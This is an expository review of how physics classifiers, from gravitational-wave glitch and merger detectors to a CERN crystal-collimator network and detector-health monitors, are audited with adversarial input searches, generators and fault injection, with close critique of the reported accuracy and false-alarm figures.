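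One month is also very short for measuring a rate of one false alarm a month, because the loudest one or two noise events set the threshold. Between the two columns, the version with training-month spectra lost 30% of its detections, while the other version lost 10%. Nagarajan and Messenger attribute such losses mainly to unfamiliar noise spectra, but warn that a single difficult glitch could have the same effect.

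In a separate test, they checked what Sage and PyCBC reported at the times of known glitches. The two programs rejected glitches about equally well. In a version of Sage trained differently, no Livingston glitch scored above the threshold for one false alarm a day, and no Hanford glitch scored above the threshold for 100 a month. Although this version rejected glitches well, it found 13% fewer mergers than PyCBC at one false alarm a month.

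Sage did not seem to perform worse on glitch types that were rare in its training data than on common ones. This is encouraging, but it does not show how Sage would perform on types absent from training, and Nagarajan and Messenger caution that the result may be due to the small test set. Sage would suit the test in which glitch families are removed from the training data. Training takes about 80 hours, so retraining once for each of seven families would take a little over three weeks on one graphics processor. The main difficulty would be finding and removing every example of a family from about 160 days of training noise.

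### When the glitch is the target

GSpyNetTree-O4 has the opposite task of checking possible mergers for glitches. Its false positives are therefore reports of glitches in data that contain none, such as a clean recording of a real merger. A merger detector that reported the merger in that same recording would be correct.

The tool's three classifiers, for candidates of different masses, wrongly reported a glitch in 2.9%, 3.4% and 4.0% of test recordings without one. If 30 of 100 real candidates had a glitch nearby, the middle classifier would find 29 of the 30 and wrongly report a glitch for two or three of the other 70. These errors don't automatically remove a merger from the catalogue, because human reviewers also use the results of other tools.

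The previous version made a more serious error when a merger and a glitch occurred together. It could give only one answer, and it labelled more than 60% of such mergers as glitches alone. The developers redesigned the tool so that it can report both, and trained it on many overlapping examples.

The previous version was also less reliable on glitch types that were rare or missing in its training data. One of these, Low-frequency Lines, became the most common type in a trial period just before the fourth observing run. The developers added it to the training data for the new version and tested that version on unfamiliar glitch shapes. When a detector changes in this way, an auditor can train a network on data from before the change and test it on glitches from afterwards.

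## Searching for inputs that make a gravitational-wave network report a signal

An input search can find inputs that fool a network but appear in no collection of recorded or simulated glitches. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (*Convolutional neural networks*, 2019) ran such a search on a network that detects black-hole mergers. They had already tested the network on recorded noise and on simulated and real mergers.

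### How well the network worked

The network reads data from both LIGO detectors and gives a score between 0 and 1 for every time step, 2,048 times a second. The score should be close to 1 for the 0.2 seconds around a merger and close to 0 at all other times. Each score depends on two seconds of data from each detector.

The researchers trained the network on 32,768 eight-second examples of real LIGO noise and added simulated mergers to three quarters of them. To turn the network's scores into detections, a program averages them over 256 time steps (an eighth of a second) and marks the stretches where the average exceeds 0.5. The middle of each stretch is the detection time. A detection counts as correct if it falls within 0.05 seconds of the true merger time.

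With these default settings, the network found about 89% of the simulated mergers in 16,384 test examples and made a false detection every 19.5 minutes on average. The paper's conclusion gives 86% and 40 minutes without stating the settings. The researchers also tried other thresholds and averaging windows, 45 combinations in all. Stricter combinations find fewer mergers but make fewer false detections, so the conclusion's figures probably come from one of these rather than from the defaults.

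The figure of one false detection every 19.5 minutes also counts real detections that were more than 0.05 seconds off and second detections of the same merger, so it doesn't measure only the network's response to noise. Using only the 4,096 test examples without a merger, about nine hours of data, would exclude both. At one every 19.5 minutes, the network would make about 74 false detections a day, while LIGO's whole first observing run yielded only three mergers. Gebhard and colleagues therefore recommend such networks only for quickly flagging moments that a slower search then checks.

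The network also found all ten black-hole mergers in the first catalogue of gravitational waves. It missed the eleventh event, a merger of two neutron stars, but its training data contained no such mergers. All the training noise came from the first observing run and some of the ten mergers came from the second, so the network worked despite some change in the detectors. Ten detections out of ten are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The ten signals were also fairly strong, with signal-to-noise ratios between 9.5 and 30.9, and the network found nearly all simulated mergers with ratios above 11.

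### Working backwards from a false detection

The input search uses the same mathematics as training, but it leaves the network's internal numbers alone and adjusts the data:

1. Choose a test example that contains only noise, and cut it to three seconds. This is the starting input x.
2. Write down the desired output y. It lasts about one second, because each score needs two seconds of data, and it is 0 everywhere except between 0.45 and 0.55 seconds, where it is 1.
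3. Apply any constraint on the input, for example by replacing negative values with zero.
4. Run the network and calculate how far its output F(x) is from y.
5. Calculate how that distance would change with each data point, and move every point a little in the direction that reduces it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the program has made 256 adjustments.
7. Subtract the original noise from the final input. The remainder is what the search added.

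The distance in step 4 is a weighted sum of two standard measures, averaged over all time steps:

distance = w₁ · mean[−y · ln F(x) − (1 − y) · ln(1 − F(x))] + w₂ · mean[(F(x) − y)²]

Gebhard and colleagues chose the weights w₁ and w₂ to suit each search. Both measures also penalise high scores outside the chosen tenth of a second, so the search has to produce what looks like a single detection in that interval and can't succeed by raising every score.

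The researchers plotted the network's scores before averaging, but averaging would not have removed a false detection that matched the target. A tenth of a second is about 205 time steps, so averaging a perfect match over 256 steps would give 205/256, or 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would reject it, but an auditor could then search for an input that produces a longer detection.

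### What the search added to the noise

Gebhard and colleagues reasoned that if the network responded only to gravitational waves, the additions should look like gravitational waves. Matched filtering would pass this test, because its output rises fastest when the program adds the template itself. A search starting from noise would therefore add the waveform predicted for a merger.

Some of the network's additions rose in frequency and strength, as a merger's signal does. Others had no such pattern, but the network still reported a merger, as the target required.

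The researchers then repeated the search under three constraints:

| Constraint on the input | Why a real recording would not look like this |
|---|---|
| The strain is never negative | Noise and gravitational waves both swing above and below zero |
| The strain is exactly zero for a quarter of a second around the reported merger | A working detector always records some noise |
| The strain stays very close to zero throughout | The detector is never that quiet |

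The search found successful inputs under all three conditions. The second result is weaker evidence against the network than the other two. The network was trained on black holes as light as 10 solar masses, and a pair of those stays above 20 cycles a second for about six seconds before merging. A network could reasonably report such a merger from the data before the gap.

Gebhard and colleagues judged the additions by eye and published selected examples. They don't report how many searches succeeded or how closely each addition matched a predicted wave. An auditor could calculate each addition's best match with the templates to separate clear failures from additions that contain a partly hidden merger.

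### Could such an input occur by itself?

Gebhard and colleagues call the constrained examples physically unrealistic and largely accept the objection that they will never occur, since nobody will tamper with LIGO's data one point at a time. They are more worried by the unconstrained examples, in which a small change to ordinary noise was enough to make the network report a signal. They call for future research to measure how likely such inputs are to occur by accident.

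A simplified network shows why the size of the change matters. Each score depends on two seconds of data from two detectors, or 8,192 numbers. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, that all the weights have the same size, and that the noise is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A search that shifts each number by ε in the helpful direction raises the score as much as a natural fluctuation of

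ε · √8,192 ≈ 90 · ε standard deviations

If the search needs a shift of 0.1, noise would have to fluctuate by nine standard deviations to have the same effect, which would practically never happen. If the search needs only 0.05, the fluctuation is about 4.5 standard deviations, which noise exceeds about once in 340,000 independent two-second windows, or once every eight days.

These figures don't apply to the 2019 network, because real networks are not weighted sums and LIGO's noise is not perfectly Gaussian. But they support the researchers' view that small changes are more worrying. They also suggest that an auditor should report the size of the smallest change that works, relative to the noise.

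The false-alarm rate itself is the total probability of all the target-free inputs that raise an alarm:

false-alarm rate per window = Σ p(x), over every target-free x with f(x) > t

Here p(x) is the probability that the sensor produces the input x when no target is present. A successful search finds one x that belongs in the sum, but it doesn't measure p(x) or count the other inputs that belong there. Repeating the search wouldn't help, because the program chooses inputs by how much they raise the score, not by how often they occur. Even if every search succeeded, false alarms could still be either frequent or extremely rare.

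A noise probe estimates this sum directly. The rate of one false detection every 19.5 minutes already includes any such fooling inputs in the recorded noise that Gebhard and colleagues used for testing. The remaining risk comes from inputs too rare to appear in about 36 hours of test data, and from noise unlike the test noise. The researchers point out that LIGO's noise changes from hour to hour, which makes the second risk hard to estimate.

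An auditor can test an input that triggers the network by adding the same pattern to hundreds of new stretches of background noise. If the network no longer reports a signal, the pattern worked only with the original noise. If it reports a signal nearly every time, the pattern is a possible artefact, and engineers can search for it in months of recordings or investigate which part of the instrument could produce it.

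### A generator trained to fool a classifier

A gradient search must be rerun for each fooling input. In *Towards a robust and reliable deep learning approach*, Jadhav, Shrivastava and Mitra (2023) instead trained networks to produce many fooling inputs. Their merger classifier takes a one-second spectrogram from a single detector. It correctly classified 99.55% of the validation examples, which included recorded glitches.

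They kept the classifier fixed and trained five generators against it. A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and training adjusts the generator to reduce

−ln f(G(z))

where f is the classifier's score. The quantity is 0 when the score is 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. After about five passes of training, the generators produced pictures that showed nothing recognisable but scored above 0.99.

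These pictures are even further from a real recording than the altered noise of 2019. Software computes each real picture from a strain recording, and neighbouring points share much of the same data, so their values can't vary independently. A generator that sets the points directly isn't bound by this constraint, so some of its pictures may not correspond to any possible recording. An auditor could avoid this by having the generator produce strain and converting that to a picture with the usual software.

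Jadhav and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier by training it alongside the five generators. As the generators' pictures exposed weaknesses, the classifier learned to reject them. They also kept training it on mergers, Gaussian noise and glitches, because in a trial with mergers alone it had reported signals too often. By the end of the 400 passes, the generators produced pictures that resembled real mergers.

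After retraining, the classifier's AUC on real LIGO data fell from 0.989 to 0.984 for separating simulated mergers from glitches, and rose from 0.976 to 0.989 for separating them from the ordinary false candidates of a matched-filter search. The retrained classifier was probably slightly worse at rejecting glitches and better at rejecting ordinary candidates. The researchers attribute both changes to statistical fluctuation, but with about 5,000 examples of each kind, the sampling error of each difference is only about 0.002.

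The evidence that the repair made the classifier harder to fool is indirect. Jadhav and colleagues found that the retrained classifier's internal layers picked out fewer and less repetitive features, which they consider desirable. A direct test would keep the retrained classifier unchanged and train new generators against it from new starting points. New generators and starting points matter because, as they explain, each generator explores only a limited region of the possible pictures. They consider complete robustness practically impossible.

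### Fooling a detector of self-replicating programs

In both gravitational-wave studies, researchers had to judge by eye whether an input contained a merger. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, used a problem in which they could look up every right answer. Their experiment involved no sensor, so it can't show how a classifier responds to sensor artefacts, but it can be used to compare how easily a search finds a fooling input with how often one turns up by chance.

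They worked with Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves and evolve. Each program is a string of instructions, written as letters from an alphabet of 26. An earlier project had checked all 26⁹ (about 5.43 trillion) nine-letter strings and found exactly 36,171 that can replicate.

Gupta and Adami trained a neural network to tell these replicators from randomly chosen strings. On a test set with 3,618 of each, the network correctly classified every replicator and misclassified two random strings as replicators, for an accuracy of 99.97%.

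Their search needs only the network's scores:

1. Start from a string of nine letters.
2. Change one letter at random.
3. Keep the change if the score rises, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, up to 300 times in total.

The searches started from 26 strings of one repeated letter, such as nine a's, and 26 random strings, with 30 searches from each string. All 1,560 searches ended with a string that the network wrongly classified as a replicator. The average score reached about 0.8 after 50 tries and rounded to 1.0000 after 150. This is quick, since a single string has 225 neighbours that differ from it by one letter.

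Most of the final strings differed from the nearest replicator by three or four letters. Fewer than 1% of all strings are within three letters of a replicator, so the search had moved towards the replicators without reaching them. Gupta and Adami conclude that the network had learned roughly which letters replicators have in which positions, but not the exact combinations that make them work. The ordinary test was easy to pass because random strings seldom come close enough to a replicator to expose this weakness.

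The result held for most of the other classifiers tested, but not equally. A random forest had an average best score of 41% when searches started from repeated letters and 75% when they started from random strings. Some of those scores were correct, because 13% and 26% of the searches, respectively, ended on a real replicator. In the university's account, *It's disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens* (Smith, 2026), Gupta says they could fool the AI every time. This applies to the main network and several others, but not to every classifier in the paper. The main network scored 99.97% on unseen examples and failed on those the search had chosen, so Smith is wrong to write that it did far worse on examples it had never seen.

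### Easy to find, rare by chance

| | Gradient search (2019) | Generator (2023) | Letter changes (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program produces | Three seconds of strain from two detectors | A one-second picture | A nine-letter string |
| Access to the classifier | Its internal calculations | Its internal calculations | Its scores |
| Effort | 256 adjustments per input | About five passes of training | About 150 tries per input |
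| Check that the answer is wrong | By eye | By eye | A complete list of replicators |
| Frequency of false alarms on random inputs | One per 19.5 minutes, including mistimed detections | Not measured as a rate for the pictures found | 2 in 3,618 |

In Gupta and Adami's experiment, every search succeeded, but only about one random string in 1,800 raised a false alarm. That estimate rests on only two false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 500 to one in 15,000. At one in 1,800, a set of 300 random strings would have about a 15% chance of including a false alarm. This is consistent with their control experiment, in which the search accepted every change whether or not the score rose, and the average best score after 300 tries from random strings was 19%.

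Adami told Smith that the number of fooling strings is vast, "so the likelihood of encountering such a sequence is substantial". The number is vast, at about 3 billion (one in 1,800 of 5.43 trillion strings), but that doesn't make the likelihood substantial, because harmless strings are far more numerous. Someone who tested 100 random strings would have only about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Adami's concern is more convincing when applied to the reliability of a positive result. Only one string in 150 million is a replicator, so screening random strings with this network would produce about 83,000 false alarms for every real replicator. The network's precision on the test set was 99.94% only because half of the strings in that set were replicators.

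The rate also depends on where the strings come from. Before the search changed any letters, the 26 strings of one repeated letter had an average score of 0.14, as if three or four of them had fooled the network completely. The average for random strings was zero to four decimal places. The repeated-letter strings were unlike the training data, as the output of a stuck sensor might be.

Gupta and Adami fear something similar in space, where a sample from another planet may be unlike anything in a classifier's training data. Real instruments would measure a sample's chemistry rather than read a string of letters, so Gupta and Adami write that their study can only suggest a weakness in that setting. Smith reports that they plan to repeat the test with real-world data. The new test would be more informative if they also ran the classifier on many lifeless samples that no search had altered.

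Adami proposes an independent check by a person, though he notes that a rover on Mars may have to decide without one. Scharf, quoted in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, suggests adding an "unknown" category alongside "life" and "no life". This may help only partly, since VIGILant's low-confidence label missed most of the unfamiliar glitches at Virgo. If a classifier has an "unknown" category, its auditor should also search again for inputs that score high for "life" and low for "unknown".

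## A particle-accelerator classifier tested within plausible sensor noise

An input search is more useful to an auditor if the sensor could have produced every input the search finds. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tried to meet this condition at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. Their classifier helps operators align crystals that protect the Large Hadron Collider from stray particles. The search could add only changes about as large as normal sensor noise, but it still altered the network's answer on about a fifth of the test recordings.

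### Finding the right angle with two monitors

The LHC sends beams of protons or heavier nuclei around a 27-kilometre ring. Some particles stray and form a halo around the beam. If they hit a superconducting magnet, they can heat it until it stops superconducting. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal at the edge of the beam. Particles that enter almost parallel to its layers of atoms follow the bend, an effect called channelling, and end up in an absorber.

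D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues, in *Prospects to Apply Machine Learning to Optimize the Operation*, explain that at the LHC's top energy, particles must enter the crystal within 2.5 microradians (millionths of a radian) of its layers to be channelled. The crystal's mount can turn through 20,000 microradians, but the signs of channelling span only a few tens. Operators rotate the crystal slowly and watch two beam-loss monitors, which detect the radiation from particles hitting equipment. When channelling begins, losses fall at the crystal and rise sharply at the absorber.

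The network reads a window of up to 630 readings from each monitor and chooses one of three classes:

- channelling, when the window shows the crystal at a good angle
- partial well, when other layers in the crystal trap some particles, causing a shallower dip in losses that operators don't want
- no channelling, when the window shows neither

A false report of channelling can make an operator stop the scan at a poor angle, which makes the collimator less effective. A missed report means repeating the scan. D'Andrea and colleagues considered the false report more harmful, so they judged an early version of the network by its precision. *Crystal Channelling Optimisation in the LHC Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that drifts in the crystals' angle made the system less effective at removing stray particles while the LHC was running for physics.

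Fink and colleagues call the classifier availability-critical, a term for systems whose failures mainly cause downtime. Operators usually align the crystals with low-intensity beams and read the network's output themselves, so a single wrong answer is unlikely to damage the machine. The researchers tested the network partly because future accelerators may rely less on human operators.

### What counts as plausible noise

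The search can change the reading of sensor c at time t by

σ_c · (0.10 · u_t + 0.02 · v_t,c)

Here σ_c is the standard deviation of that sensor's readings in the window. The search varies u_t and v_t,c between −1 and 1. Both sensors share u_t because they respond to the same beam, while v_t,c represents each sensor's own electronic noise.

Suppose the standard deviation is 50 units at the crystal and 200 at the absorber. At any moment the search can raise both readings together, by up to 5 units at the crystal and 20 at the absorber, and then move each separately by up to 1 and 4 units. It can't raise the crystal reading by 6 while lowering the absorber reading by 24.

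Fink and colleagues took the limits of 0.10 and 0.02 from an unpublished analysis of normal recordings and regard them as a cautious upper limit on plausible noise. They scale both kinds of noise by the window's own standard deviation, which is questionable. A tall peak in the losses increases the standard deviation, so the search may add more noise to windows that contain one. That is reasonable for beam fluctuations but less so for electronic noise, which need not grow with the signal.

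The limits also restrict the size of each change but not the pattern. As in the gravitational-wave search, the program can shift every value in the direction that favours a wrong answer. Real noise shifts some values in that direction and others the opposite way, so it might almost never have the same effect. Fink and colleagues don't report how often random noise within their limits changes the network's answer, which an auditor could easily measure.

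### Running the search through the preprocessing

Before each window reaches the network, the software normalises each sensor's readings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the start until the window has 630 values per sensor.

Normalisation turns the window (1, 2, 3) into (−1, 0, 1). Suppose a search changes the normalised values directly and raises the last one to 1.1. The mean is then 0.033, but normalisation always gives a mean of zero, so no real signal could produce (−1, 0, 1.1). If the sensor's last reading rises from 3 to 3.1, the normalised window becomes (−0.98, −0.03, 1.02). All three values change, and the last rises by less than 0.02.

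Padding causes a similar problem. A window of 200 readings has 430 zeros in front of it, and a search that doesn't exclude this padding can change all 430, although no sensor reading affects them.

Fink and colleagues therefore put the preparation steps inside the search:

1. Choose values for u and v.
2. Add the resulting noise to the original sensor readings.
3. Normalise and pad the altered window as the deployed software does.
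4. Run the network.
5. Calculate, back through all these steps, how each value of u and v affects the answer, and adjust them.
6. Repeat from step 2.

They could run this with two standard programs, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), without changing either.

### How many answers changed

The network's ordinary (clean) accuracy was 0.939 on 296 test windows. The full set of 1,689 windows came from hundreds of scans, and Fink and colleagues don't say whether windows from the same scan could appear in both the training and test data. If they did, the network may be less accurate on new scans.

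Robust accuracy is the share of windows for which a search finds no allowed change that alters the network's answer. The table compares the robust accuracy the programs reported with the values obtained after the researchers ran each altered window through the deployed software and discarded the invalid ones.

| What the search took into account | Program | Reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
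| Normalisation, padding and shared noise | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Normalisation, padding and shared noise | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Padding and shared noise, with the original mean and standard deviation | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Normalisation and shared noise | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| None of these | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

The naive search in the bottom row could change any normalised value by up to 0.12. It appeared to fool the network on 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of these cases passed the check. An auditor who trusted the value of 0.095 would have blamed the network for about 200 failures that the monitors could not have caused.

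A search that discards impossible inputs only afterwards can miss possible ones, because it may concentrate on impossible changes. ART found 48 successes when it took the padding into account, but when it ignored the padding, only 24 of its successes passed the check. The value of 0.919 therefore makes the network look more robust than it is.

The check also seems to omit the shared noise. Fink and colleagues mention only the padding and the limit for each sensor when they describe it. The search that produced 0.669 could move the two sensors in opposite directions, which their noise model mostly rules out, yet the check discarded none of the search's 98 successes. The values of 0.669 and 0.767 therefore probably apply to a looser noise model than the intended one.

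Robust accuracy can include windows whose original answer was wrong. The network misclassified 18 of the 296 windows before anyone altered them, and some of those may be among the 235 whose answers Foolbox could not change. The network's answer was therefore both right and unchanged for between 217 and 235 windows (73% to 79%).

The measure also combines errors with different consequences. A change from channelling to partial well counts the same as a change from no channelling to channelling, and the paper doesn't give separate figures. To look for spurious triggers, an auditor should start from windows without channelling and search only for changes that make the network report channelling.

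### Training on the altered windows

Fink and colleagues then tried adversarial fine-tuning. They continued training the finished network on altered windows, which a search generated during training.

| Limits (shared, separate) | Measure | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Clean accuracy | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | Robust accuracy | 0.872 | 0.919 |
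| 0.10, 0.02 | Robust accuracy | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20, 0.04 | Robust accuracy | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 18.6%, which is the rise from 0.392 to 0.578 at twice the limits that the researchers had derived from normal recordings. At the derived limits, robust accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the search could still change 41 of the 296 classifications. The gain in clean accuracy was one more correctly classified window.

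The researchers used the same kind of search for training and testing, so the network may have learned to resist only that kind. Testing the fine-tuned network with a different kind of search would help to rule this out. An auditor should also compare the results for each of the three classes before and after fine-tuning, because the network could report channelling less often and still have the same overall accuracy.

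### Why the figures are upper limits

Because an input search can miss a change that fools the classifier, the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured value but not higher. ART and Foolbox used the same search method and settings, but ART missed such a change in at least 13 windows where Foolbox found one. An auditor who runs both programs should count a window as a failure if either finds such a change.

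Formal verification could prove that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer. For neural networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Many verification programs calculate the range of values that each step of the network can produce, rather than checking each input. Normalisation makes these ranges difficult to calculate because it involves a square root and a division, and because the mean and standard deviation depend on the same readings.

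If each reading in (1, 2, 3) can vary by 0.1, the last normalised value can lie anywhere between 0.93 and 1.06. A program that calculated separate ranges for the numerator and denominator would allow 0.79 to 1.26, because it would combine values that can't occur together. Later steps can widen such ranges further until the proof fails even for a robust network. Fink and colleagues explain that each verification program would need its own method for handling normalisation, so they relied on searches.

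A verifier could instead skip the normalisation and check all small changes to the normalised window. A proof would still be valid, since it would cover all the possible changes along with some impossible ones. But the naive search had already found changes to the normalised window that altered the answer for 268 windows, so a proof at the same limits could succeed for at most 28.

### An error that lasts for 16 windows

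During a scan, the software classifies a new window after every reading, and operators follow the trend, so an error in a single window would probably matter little. Fink and colleagues looked for one noise pattern that would change the classification of a whole series of windows. Each reading had to keep the same added noise in every window that contained it, as it would in a real recording.

The test targeted windows 190 to 205 of one recording that showed all three classes. The network's classification changed from channelling to partial well throughout the target region, while the rest of the recording looked the same. The probabilities changed smoothly, so an operator would have seen no sudden jump.

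This shows that an error can persist, so waiting for several windows to agree would not reliably remove it. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings. If each window held 200 readings, windows 190 and 205 would share 185, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

The experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur, because it used one selected recording and noise designed to cause the error. The error it produced was a missed detection, which is less harmful than a false report. A similar search on a recording without channelling could test whether a false report can last as long.

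### Other definitions of a plausible change

Particle physicists have also tested networks that classify collisions by the energies and directions of the resulting particles. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for changes to these measurements that alter a network's answer. The search was designed to keep every change within the measurement uncertainty, and it penalised large changes and visible shifts in the overall distribution of each measured quantity. In three simulated tasks, it altered 2–3% of the networks' answers.

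Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, used a looser rule: their search had to preserve the distributions and correlations of the whole dataset, but changes to each collision had no fixed limit based on its measurement uncertainty. The search could, for example, raise one collision's energy from 50 to 100 units if it lowered another's from 100 to 50. When ten networks were tested on separating collisions that produce Higgs bosons from others, the search changed an average of 89% of their answers. Bechtle and colleagues use such results to estimate an upper limit on a network's vulnerability to unknown errors in the simulation, not an expected error rate.

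The tasks and networks differed, so the rules may not explain the whole gap between 3% and 89%. But *MiniFool* (2025) also found that the success of its searches depended on the assumed measurement uncertainties. Its method penalises changes more when they are large compared with those uncertainties. An auditor should therefore publish the set of allowed changes with the result, and preferably repeat the search with tighter and looser limits.

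Flek and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish altered collisions from unaltered ones. These classifiers did no better than chance when both classes of collision were mixed together. A similar test would be useful at CERN. If a classifier could easily tell the search's noise from noise recorded by the beam-loss monitors, the noise model would need more work.

### Injecting faults instead of searching

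Fink and colleagues based their limits on normal recordings, so their noise model leaves out most glitches and faults. For example, the search can't simulate a failed monitor or a spike much larger than the usual noise. An auditor can test these cases with fault injection, which adds known faults to good data.

*ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) used this method to test a program that monitors the health of particle detectors. The target is a fault, and a false alarm is a report of a fault in a healthy channel (one of the detector's separate outputs). The paper compared fixed rules written by experts with an isolation forest, a learned monitor that looks for unusual combinations of measurements. The test contained 2,720 faulty cases and 80 clean ones, all from a simulated detector.

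| Injected fault | Cases | Found by fixed rules | Found by learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead or weakened channel | 160 | 54% | 100% |
| Steady noise | 400 | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 320 | 59% | 88% |
| Changed amplification | 640 | 62% | 45% |
| Clipped peaks | 240 | 0% | 56% |
| Extra delayed pulses | 320 | 0% | 30% |
| Reduced light | 320 | 0% | 22% |
| Shifted pulses | 320 | 0% | 21% |
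| All faults | 2,720 | 33.2% | 53.9% |

The fixed rules missed four kinds of fault completely because those faults don't affect the quantities the rules check. For example, clipping the tops of large pulses changes neither the baseline noise nor the calibration value. The rules were better at detecting changes in amplification because they check the calibration value directly.

The overall percentages depend on the mix of faults. If all eight kinds counted equally, the rules would find 29% and the learned monitor 57%. Benslama also included some faults that he considered too slight to detect, and leaving them out would raise both figures. The results for each fault and severity are therefore more useful than the totals. He acknowledges that these results can't be used to predict how the monitors would handle faults that nobody has modelled.

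Neither monitor raised a false alarm on the 80 clean cases. By the rule of three's exact formula, the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

In a detector with 1,000 healthy channels, that would still allow 37 false alarms each time the program checked them all. The limit also assumes 80 independent cases, but the simulated detector has only 32 channels, so some clean cases must share a channel. If only the 32 channels count as independent, the limit rises to 8.9%.

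Benslama set the learned monitor's threshold by assuming that 7% of the training data was abnormal, close to the true share in his simulation. On a detector with hardly any faults, the same setting would mark about 7% of the training data as abnormal, and most of those alarms would be false. An auditor should therefore measure false alarms again on each new detector.

The method would also suit the CERN network. An auditor could take windows without channelling, add a spike to the absorber's monitor or make the crystal's monitor fail halfway through, and count how often the network classifies them as channelling. Fink and colleagues don't report such a test.
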